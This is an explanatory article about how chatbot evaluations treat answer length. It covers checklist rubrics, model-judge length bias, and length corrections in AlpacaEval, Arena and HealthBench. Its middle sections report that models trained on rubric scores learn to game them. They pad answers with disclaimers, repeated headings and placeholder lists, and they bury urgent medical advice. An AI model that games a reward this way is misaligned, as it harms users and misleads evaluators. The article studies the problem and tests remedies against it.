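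average of the user's own scorings + average of the similar users' scorings.

Suppose the short answer averages 7 on the user's own scorings and 5.5 on those of similar users, while the long one averages 6 and 8. The long answer has the higher total, 14 to 12.5, although the user's own history favours the short one. Using similar users' scores helps when the chatbot has little information about someone, but it can override an unusual taste. On benchmarks of personal preference, the system improved on earlier results by an average of 2.31%, and scoring repeatedly and including similar users added about 3% more.

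Asking people to explain their judgements may reveal more about how much detail they want than asking them to choose between two answers. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators explained their judgements, and the software recorded how they used the interface. A model judge given this information predicted an evaluator's new judgements up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than a judge without it. The stated reasons helped most, and the interface data often made the predictions worse. A reason such as "I stopped reading after the first paragraph" gives a judge much more information than a vote for the shorter answer.

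Personal information doesn't always help, even when there is plenty of it. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied a tool that writes personalised research reports. Four model judges had the same papers and other context as the users, plus six examples, and predicted whether a user would like or dislike parts of the tool's output. They did no better than always predicting "like", which would be right about two-thirds of the time because the researchers had matched each disliked output with two liked ones.

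The studies support a modest use of personal criteria. These criteria can improve predictions of a person's choices by several percentage points, mostly when they draw on that person's own past choices or reasons, but many of the predictions are still wrong. None of the results isolates preferences about detail, which may be easier to predict than taste in general because people can state them in a few words.

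### Leaving the choice to the user

If a chatbot can't predict how much detail someone wants, it can let them decide, most simply through a setting. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.5 describes a verbosity control for developers, with medium as the default and low as the suggested starting point for concise answers. But users can choose for themselves only if the application gives them access to this control. Otherwise, the developer decides for them.

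A written instruction can do the same, but its effect depends on the model. *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted answers. OpenAI's November 2026 guide to the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the opposite tendency. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the new model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old "be concise" prompts.

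A Chinese summary of the guide, 新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), includes OpenAI's sample prompts. Three of them call for more words where a reader would otherwise have to fill a gap. In one, OpenAI asks the model to give enough background for the user to follow its thinking. In another, for messages to other people, OpenAI tells the model to consider who will read them and to add context the reader probably lacks. In the third, OpenAI warns the model against carrying over abbreviations from its working notes and asks for a final answer that makes sense without the earlier progress updates.

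Because of the change of default, evaluators who test both models with the same "be concise" prompt may mark the newer one down for thin answers that it would not have given without the prompt. A fair comparison would test each model with and without the instruction. Counting tokens can't replace reading the answers. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but that count includes reasoning that users don't read.

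A chatbot can also give a short answer and offer more. Whether this saves time depends on how many people need the rest. Suppose that the extra material has 100 words and takes 25 seconds to read, while asking for it and waiting takes 40 seconds. If a share *p* of users need it, the long answer wastes an average of 25 × (1 − *p*) seconds, and the short answer with an offer wastes 40 × *p*. The short answer is better when

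40p < 25(1 − p),

or when fewer than about 38% of users need the extra material.

This calculation assumes that everyone who needs more detail will ask for it, but a person who doesn't know that blood thinners make a nosebleed more serious has no reason to ask about them. A rubric should therefore give credit for an offer of background, such as how blood vessels in the nose work, but require urgent warnings in the first answer. An offer is also a poor way to end a practical task. The sample prompts in *Using GPT-6* include instructions to finish the requested work and not stop at offering to continue.

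A layered answer avoids the extra turn by putting everything in one reply, with the most widely needed part first. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* similarly asks for a short overview before the details of a complex task, and sets tighter limits for simple questions. In the nosebleed example, the first layer would contain the instructions and the warning about head injuries, the second would cover aftercare, and the last could explain the anatomy. Since readers give most attention to the beginning of an answer, a grader should check the content of the first layer as well as the whole answer.

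### When taste and understanding differ

All these methods give users more of what they like, which may not be what helps them. A student might prefer three-line answers because they are pleasant to read, then fail an exam because those answers left out the explanations. Researchers' measures can miss this. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated conversations with four models on how much they preferred each one, how engaging it was, and how likely it was that the model knew their preferences. Preference and engagement were the most strongly correlated pair, and none of the ratings measured understanding.

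Some research suggests that making a task easier for users can reduce what they learn. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which highly automated note-taking with AI reduced people's immediate effort but also reduced how much they later understood and remembered. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used a model judge to compare personalised answers with generic ones. Personalised answers were more emotionally aligned with the user, while the effect on the model's independence from the user's views depended on the model's role. The study didn't test what users learned, so it supports the concern only indirectly.

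Inferring what helps someone learn is harder than inferring what they like. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models took pairs of answers and wrote a persona for each answer, describing a user who might prefer it, even if raters had rejected it. Another model then used the persona to choose between the two answers, and the persona counted as accurate if the model chose the answer it was written for. Accuracy was lowest on a dataset of memory aids, where the persona had to explain why an answer would help someone learn. The paper recommends asking people for their reasons in such cases.

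One argument for short answers is that users know their own purpose. Someone who needs a command to count the lines in a file may not want to learn how it works, and a grader who insisted on an explanation would be replacing the user's purpose with a teacher's. Even a student preparing for an exam may want a three-line answer because they are only checking one formula.

The reply is more convincing about the user's purpose than about the means of achieving it. A person with a nosebleed knows they want it to stop, but may not know which facts about their health affect how to stop it. The user's wishes should therefore determine the style, background and depth of explanation, while an expert decides which points the answer can't safely leave out. If the user says they want to learn, an evaluator can test what the user understood instead of asking whether they liked the answer.

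The same user can rate the same answer differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored identical answers to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for large differences, so these cases don't show how common such differences are. But they are a reason to trust a repeated request for brevity more than a single low rating of a long answer.

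A rubric can score how well an answer fits the user's preferences separately from how good its content is. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) uses a model judge to give separate scores from 1 to 5 for recognising the user's preference, following it, and providing helpful content. Suppose a user has asked for short answers. A brief reply that omits an essential warning might get 5 for following the preference and 2 for helpfulness, while a long, complete one gets 2 and 5. These two scores average 3.5 for both replies, so an evaluator who published only the average would hide that the brief reply is dangerous while the long one is only irritating.

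## Why checklist scores tend to reward longer answers

Once a grader has checked an answer against a list of criteria, somebody has to turn the verdicts into a score. The usual method is to add up points. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, each criterion has a weight, positive for something an answer should do and negative for something it should avoid, and

score = (points for desired items met + points for undesired items avoided) / all points.

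The points for an item are the size of its weight without the minus sign, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the nine relevant points about nosebleeds become nine presence-based criteria, and that the physician adds one absence-based criterion, against medical names the user doesn't need. If each criterion is worth one point, the scores are

short answer: (5 + 1) / 10 = 0.6

long answer: (8 + 0) / 10 = 0.8.

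The long answer loses a point for mentioning Kiesselbach's plexus but gains three that the short answer misses. If the absence-based criterion is worth *w* points instead, the short answer scores (5 + *w*) / (9 + *w*) and the long one 8 / (9 + *w*). They tie at 0.67 when *w* is 3. The short answer ranks first only if the physician treats a few unnecessary medical names as worse than leaving out three pieces of advice, including the warning about head injuries.

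HealthBench's own formula subtracts penalties from the points earned, then divides by the total positive points available. Under this formula, the short answer scores 5/9 and the long one scores 7/9. They would still tie if the penalty were 3.

The long answer may deserve its higher score if the user needs the extra advice. But the formula would also give 0.8 to a much longer answer with the same eight points. An answer can fail a yes-or-no criterion only once, so after the first unnecessary medical name, further ones don't lower the score. Adding a paragraph on the history of the word "epistaxis" would leave the long answer's score unchanged, and if that paragraph included the advice about blood thinners, the score would rise to 0.9.

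A writer who can't see the checklist scores best by including anything that might be on it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that pad their answers to satisfy criteria about completeness.

### Training a model on checklist scores

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a model to raise such a score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, and a model judge checked the answers against it.

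Training of this kind can go wrong because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric omits something important. To find the judge's mistakes, the researchers gave the same answers and rubrics to three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three models.

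With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges mistakenly accepted part of a requirement as the whole, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. For example, a judge might see "get medical help if you are worried" and mark the warning about head injuries as present.

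The medical answers still became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge, compared with 4.1 times as long with the weak one.

To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers had a panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

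| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and conciseness fell by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Length may partly explain the drop in factual correctness. Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was about the same. The judges score correctness by the number of errors, giving the lowest mark for five or more, so a longer answer can score worse even if its claims are just as reliable as a shorter one's. Still, a patient who acts on every claim is worse off with three false ones than with one.

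### What the criteria were about

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics focused much more on what to include than on what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria for 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Criteria for specific statements of fact alone made up about half of the total.

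During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. They are probably among the easiest criteria to meet, since advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

This imbalance is unsurprising, since rubric writers can't predict every kind of padding. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives an example in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also explains how the milky substance dissolves in acid gets the same nine points, although the user doesn't need that fact.

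HealthBench's rubric is less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's answers averaged 3,444 characters, up from 2,067 before training, and conciseness fell by 1.38 points. The panel's verdicts with and without the rubric also conflicted less. Among prompts with a clear winner in both cases, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the original model on 57% without it.

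The smaller conflict fits the idea that a balanced rubric agrees better with an overall judgement. But HealthBench's balance can't explain the smaller growth in length, because the model trained only on RubricHub's rubrics.

The evidence linking rubric structure to answer length is correlational. When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), while meeting more absence-based criteria showed no such relationship. But many things change together during training, and the researchers didn't train a second model on rubrics with a different balance of the two. They also ran each configuration only once.

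The judges that preferred the original model were also models. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a longer list with several errors. Human readers often favour longer answers, so without those instructions they might have rated the trained model more highly.

### What an extra sentence earns

A more direct test is to edit an answer and see how its score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, again using RubricHub rubrics. The table gives the average change in the checklist score on a 100-point scale.

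| Edit to the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer and keep the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer shouldn't change its score, so changes of about one point are probably noise. By that standard, removing the most important advice did not meaningfully lower the score. If the effects add together, an answer that left out its main recommendation but named one more checklist item would score about six points higher.

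The experiment shows what the scoring rewards before any model is trained on it. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on the checklist scores, and its average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Its score on the HealthBench criteria written for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written HealthBench criteria for what the researchers call appropriateness, which is whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

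The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a wordy answer.

The harm varied by field. The researchers also trained models for science, general dialogue and writing, and scored these and the medical model on general criteria for appropriateness. The score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two model judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained writing model to the original. In science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained model, while the other preferred the original in 90% of the pairs where it had a clear preference. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end, but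 they leave the question open.

### Longer answers without higher marks

Rubric grading doesn't always favour the wordier writer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations graded all the answers.

On a typical question, longer answers got higher marks. For each judge, the median rank correlation between length and score was somewhere from 0.60 to 0.74. But the writer with the longer answers had almost no advantage overall. Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520, and their mean scores were 0.868 and 0.875 out of 1. (Most of the text was Chinese, which needs far fewer characters than English.)

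Lin explains the reversal by separating completeness from style. On any one question, an answer that covers more of what the examiners wanted tends to be longer, but it gets its marks for the content. Sonnet's wordier style added almost nothing to its scores. Luna's scores rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort while its answers stayed about the same length, so a model could improve without writing more.

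The two results can also both be true because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a win. Suppose a wordy writer scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80 on three questions, and a concise one scores 0.85, 0.85 and 1.00. The longer answer scores higher on two of the three questions, but both writers average 0.90.

Lin compared only two model families, so a preference for length could be hidden if Sonnet's answers were weaker in other ways. No human examiner marked the answers, so the study can't show whether the judges' marks were right. The exams also differ from health questions, because 16 of the 24 exam questions had an official answer. A question about a nosebleed has no such answer to keep a judge from favoring length. When Lin removed the detailed criteria from a subset of the exam questions but kept the official answer, the judges agreed with each other as well as before (0.89, where 1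 means that they are interchangeable). When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell to 0.63.

Lin also graded finished answers, and nobody trained a model on the scores. A scoring rule can seem fair on ordinary answers and still have weaknesses that training would expose.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) is a better counterexample because it involved training. It groups HealthBench's physician-written criteria by meaning and reduces them to 29 general ones. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average, and a judge checks the answer against them. All the selected criteria count equally.

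After training on these scores, answers became shorter.

| Rubric used in training | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' criteria for each question | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

The Health-SCORE models also did about as well on HealthBench's original criteria as models trained directly on those criteria, so their answers became brief without losing content.

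One of the 29 criteria penalizes answers that are long, redundant or full of unnecessary detail. It may have helped keep answers short, but the researchers didn't repeat the training without it. It also can't explain why answers shrank to 425 tokens when training used the physicians' criteria.

The type of task may be a better explanation. The training questions came from the part of HealthBench about health data, which includes writing medical notes. In one example, a user gives a few facts about a child's ear infection and asks for a structured note. The original model added examination findings the user never mentioned, along with advice on pain relief, and scored −0.25. The trained model arranged the facts it was given and scored 0.82. An invented finding is an error in a medical record, so a criterion against making things up also keeps the note short.

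The amount of training may matter too. The Health-SCORE experiments took about 30 hours of processor time in total, while each of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues took more than 500 hours on faster chips. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model can still exploit a rubric with shorter answers, for example by using stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers.

### Adding criteria and changing their weights

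An evaluator can adjust the total score for length, as OpenAI does with HealthBench, or change the checklist itself. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed three changes for future work: more criteria against bad behaviour, different weights, and criteria that change during training. Other studies, one of which predates their paper, have tested versions of all three.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the widest comparison, in which the same small model was trained on the same medical prompts with one change to the scoring each time. The table gives averages over three training runs, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

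| Training score | Appropriateness | Question-specific criteria | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary checklist | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Checklist with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Checklist with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Checklist with a criterion for staying in scope | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
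| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

The added criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It raised appropriateness by about 8 points without lowering the other score, which supports the view that gaps in the rubric were part of the problem. But the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some of the improvement comes from targeting what those criteria measure.

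The criterion was worth between a fifth and a half of all the original points combined, yet answers were only about 9% shorter than with the ordinary checklist. One possible reason is that an answer can fail the criterion only once, so any further padding loses no more points and may still earn some on other criteria.

The judge's mistakes could also have weakened the penalty. Before training, it failed 54% of the original model's answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 82% when the researchers added terms from the checklist, but only to 57% when they deleted the key sentence. The judge therefore reacted mostly to extra detail and hardly at all to a missing decision. The stronger DeepSeek judge reviewed a sample of the failed answers with extra detail and considered about two-thirds of the failures unjustified.

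Changing the weights did no better than the ordinary checklist. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests, but appropriateness stayed at about 25. A separate study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. Late in training, it scored 27.0% on difficult HealthBench questions, compared with 28.2% for unchanged weights.

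Neither scheme mainly raised the weight of criteria against padding, so these results don't rule out the solution in the nosebleed example. But in RubricHub's medical rubrics, absence-based criteria would need about ten times their present weight to count as much as presence-based ones. The judge's mistakes on those criteria would then also count about ten times as much.

### Changing the criteria during training

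With a fixed checklist, a model has time to learn the list's weak points. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a method that updates the list during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It then writes roughly eight new criteria based on the differences. For example, the comparison may reveal that the current model has started to praise its own advice as highly relevant.

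The method improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric, on tests that included science questions and general requests. These gains are in accuracy, rubric scores and win rates, so they don't show whether answers became shorter. The instructions for writing new criteria require each one to have a positive weight, so a rule against padding has to be worded as something the answer does well, such as keeping to the question.

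*Rubric Dropout* keeps the original criteria but ignores a random subset, usually 30% to 50%, at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time. To see whether answers really improved, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions from outside the training data.

With ordinary training on medical rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The gain was larger in science, from 50.4% to 57.4%. The best score at any point in training hardly changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline and would help little if a developer stopped training at the peak.

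Length was an especially clear problem for the science model trained on the full checklist, whose answers late in training all ran to the maximum the researchers allowed. Many repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy criteria about organisation without adding content.

Duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If a rubric has three versions of the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

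### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the idea that missing criteria are the main cause. Its researchers improved appropriateness by about 9 to 11 points without changing a word of the medical criteria. They did this either by having the judge read the whole checklist and give one mark from 1 to 10, or by putting criteria into groups that earn points only if the answer meets all of them. They blame adding up points, because it lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere.

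In the nosebleed example, the physician might make three groups. The first, worth five points, has the four steps for stopping the bleeding and the rule against unnecessary medical names. The second, worth three, has the three warnings about when to get help. The third, worth two, has the advice not to tilt the head back or pick the nose. The short answer completes only the first group and scores 0.5, while the long one completes only the third and scores 0.2.

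That reverses the original ranking, but the result depends on where the physician puts the rule about medical names. If the rule goes in the third group, each answer completes only the four steps in the first group, and both score 0.4. Neither answer gets anything for the second group because neither mentions blood thinners, so the long answer's warning about head injuries earns nothing, however much the user needs it.

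The study's full method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each group of criteria as a short description and add a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on appropriateness, about the same as a single overall mark, and 43.1 with the added criterion for staying in scope. With that criterion, answers were still about 9,200 characters long, three times the length of the original model's. A model can still gain by writing more because points from different groups add up.

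The two explanations are compatible. A criterion for staying in scope helped under both ways of adding up the points, and grouping helped with or without that criterion. The researchers also argue that length didn't cause the damage, because halving the maximum length left appropriateness almost unchanged. But answers under the lower limit were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so the test can't show what would happen at the original length.

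None of these changes brought appropriateness back to its original level of 54.1, though the original model's shorter answers missed more of the question-specific criteria. A model trained to imitate finished answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on both measures, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on the question-specific criteria. The answers it imitated may simply have been better than anything the small model would have written. Choosing among six finished answers also gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a checklist than hundreds of steps of training on the score. However, imitation training lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%.

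## Length bias in model judges and how scores are corrected for it

A model judge can favour long answers even without a checklist. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites earlier research in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and judges have changed since.

Length bias is the part of a model judge's preference for longer answers that their content doesn't justify. To isolate it, researchers can pad an answer without adding content and see whether the judge prefers the padded version. They can also compare the judge's choices with those of human raters.

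### Two measurements of the same judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for length bias by padding answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding facts, and five judges compared each expansion with the original. Since the content was the same, a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

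Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used ordinary answers instead. They had 21 judges choose between pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a widely used test set, and calculated the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, where 0 means no relationship. The five judges in Soumik's study were among the 21, so the two results can be compared directly.

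| Judge | Bias score with padded answers | Correlation with ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score means that the shorter answer won six more times than the longer one, which could be chance with only 50 pairs. For Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longer answer won 22 and 20 more times, which is unlikely to be chance.

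Llama has the strongest bias in one test and almost none in the other. A likely reason is that ordinary answers differ in many ways, such as accuracy, and those differences usually decide the verdict. When two answers have the same content, even a weak preference for length can decide it. The studies also gave their judges different instructions.

The correlation is harder to interpret because nobody held quality constant. A fair judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers in MT-Bench tended to be better, and a biased judge could show none if they tended to be worse. Norman and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially since 2023, but they warn against applying their result to other tasks and rubrics, and the padding scores support that warning.

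The judges could still recognise useful length. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Soumik also tried several remedies for verbosity bias, including a rubric and step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, but none consistently reduced it in every model. Evaluators therefore have to test the judge and prompt they plan to use.

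Some recent scoring models (also called reward models) have the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether such models score a correct solution to a maths problem above an incorrect one. The researchers prompted for solutions to be rewritten at two to three times their length with the same answer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| Scoring model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
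|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did much better when the correct solution was the verbose one, while the other four did worse in that case. An evaluator who assumed that every judge favors longer answers and added a penalty for length would make these newer models err more often.

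### When length deserves credit

A longer answer can win because it contains more information, and a fair judge should often reward that. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on two things:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is once the question is known. An answer gains information mass from new facts but not from repeated sentences.

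To test the idea, Hu and colleagues had a November 2023 version of GPT-4 write answers under various instructions, then judge them against its own ordinary answers. A win rate of 50% would mean an instruction made no difference.

Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost, although they contained about as much information as ordinary answers. But when prompts changed the level of detail without changing desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. This older judge therefore rewarded the information that usually comes with length, rather than length itself.

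On this account, the long nosebleed answer should get some credit for the warning about a blow to the head, but none for repeating it. The passage on humidifiers is harder to score because it adds information mass, since a reader couldn't have predicted it from the question, but is of no use to the user. Entropy can't distinguish it from the warning, so the judge has to identify it as irrelevant and lower the answer's desirability.

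The formula also describes how a judge behaves, which may differ from how it should behave. Because the formula adds its two parts together, enough extra information could make up for a false statement. A patient, for example, would rather have a short answer with the correct dose than a longer one that gives the wrong dose along with useful facts.

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, to measure how much of a model's improvement comes from writing more. It has five sets of references, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. When developers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the TÜLU 2 model on pairwise preferences, its average answer grew from 204 words to 283. Its win rate rose by 4.7 percentage points against references of the usual length and by 3.2 against references of matching length. The 70-billion-parameter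 version gained 8.3 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained in both versions after matching for length.

Matching lengths keeps the score from reflecting whether an answer's length suits the question. The judge would compare a 900-word answer about the capital of France only with another answer of 800 to 1,000 words, so the excessive length would not lower the model's score.

### Removing length from AlpacaEval

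AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's answer, and the model's score is its win rate. The designers originally did not correct for length because people showed similar length preferences in the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% by definition, rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it asked for concise answers.

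Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression that estimates how much each factor contributes to the judge's choice. In simplified notation,

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + φ × tanh(d) + I)).

*M* is the difference in strength between the model and GPT-4 Turbo, and *I* allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The difference in length, *d*, is measured in standard deviations, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function makes the effect level off by turning differences of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995 respectively.

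After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Suppose a model has *M* + *I* = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term adds 0.76, which brings the sum in the exponent to 0.36 and the win rate to 59%. Without the length term, the win rate is 40%.

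The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's score now varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. A developer could also try to cheat by cutting off a model's weak answers, so that the regression attributes the losses to their short length. To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild restriction on φ, which makes the regression attribute such losses to the model first.

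The corrected ranking also agreed better with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Models with short answers generally moved up, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places.

Hu and colleagues found a much worse match when they asked people to judge GPT-4's answers directly. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers for answers written under three instructions.

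| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Model judge, uncorrected | Model judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge's win rates were close to people's in all three rows. The gap between detailed and concise answers was about 50 percentage points for both the judge and people, so this judge favored length no more than people did. The length-controlled win rates were further from people's in every row, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

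That conclusion is too strong, because the length-controlled score measures something different. People compared a concise answer with a longer one at their actual lengths, and most preferred the longer one. The correction estimates what the result would be if the lengths were equal. An evaluator who wants to predict which answer people will pick should not correct for length. One who wants to compare two models without rewarding the wordier one has a reason to correct for it, but the correction also removes some of the credit for useful detail.

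### Style control on Arena

Li and colleagues' method for Chatbot Arena also adds a length term to a regression and then leaves that term out when ranking models. Unlike AlpacaEval, which corrects the judgments of a model, it corrects people's votes, and it accounts for formatting as well as length.

AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length, φ, separately for each model, while Arena uses the same coefficient, γ, for all of them. With a shared coefficient, a model whose extra paragraphs are useful gets the same correction as one that pads. A separate coefficient can reflect that difference, but if a model writes more on the questions it is good at, the coefficient can also include the effect of its real strengths.

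When Li and colleagues first applied style control in 2024, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The company behind the site, LMArena, shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It still publishes style-controlled data for its text ranking. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, andreferretti pointed out that the data lacked Gemini Flash 3.5, and someone from Arena updated it.

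According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also introduced two rankings in July 2026. The first considers factual accuracy and could expose long answers that win votes with false claims. AutoEvals, added later that month, uses scoring models based on millions of users' preferences, so it could reproduce the voters' preference for length unless its developers correct for it.

### How OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores

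Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's positive criteria, so OpenAI uses a simpler method to correct its scores for length. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes it.

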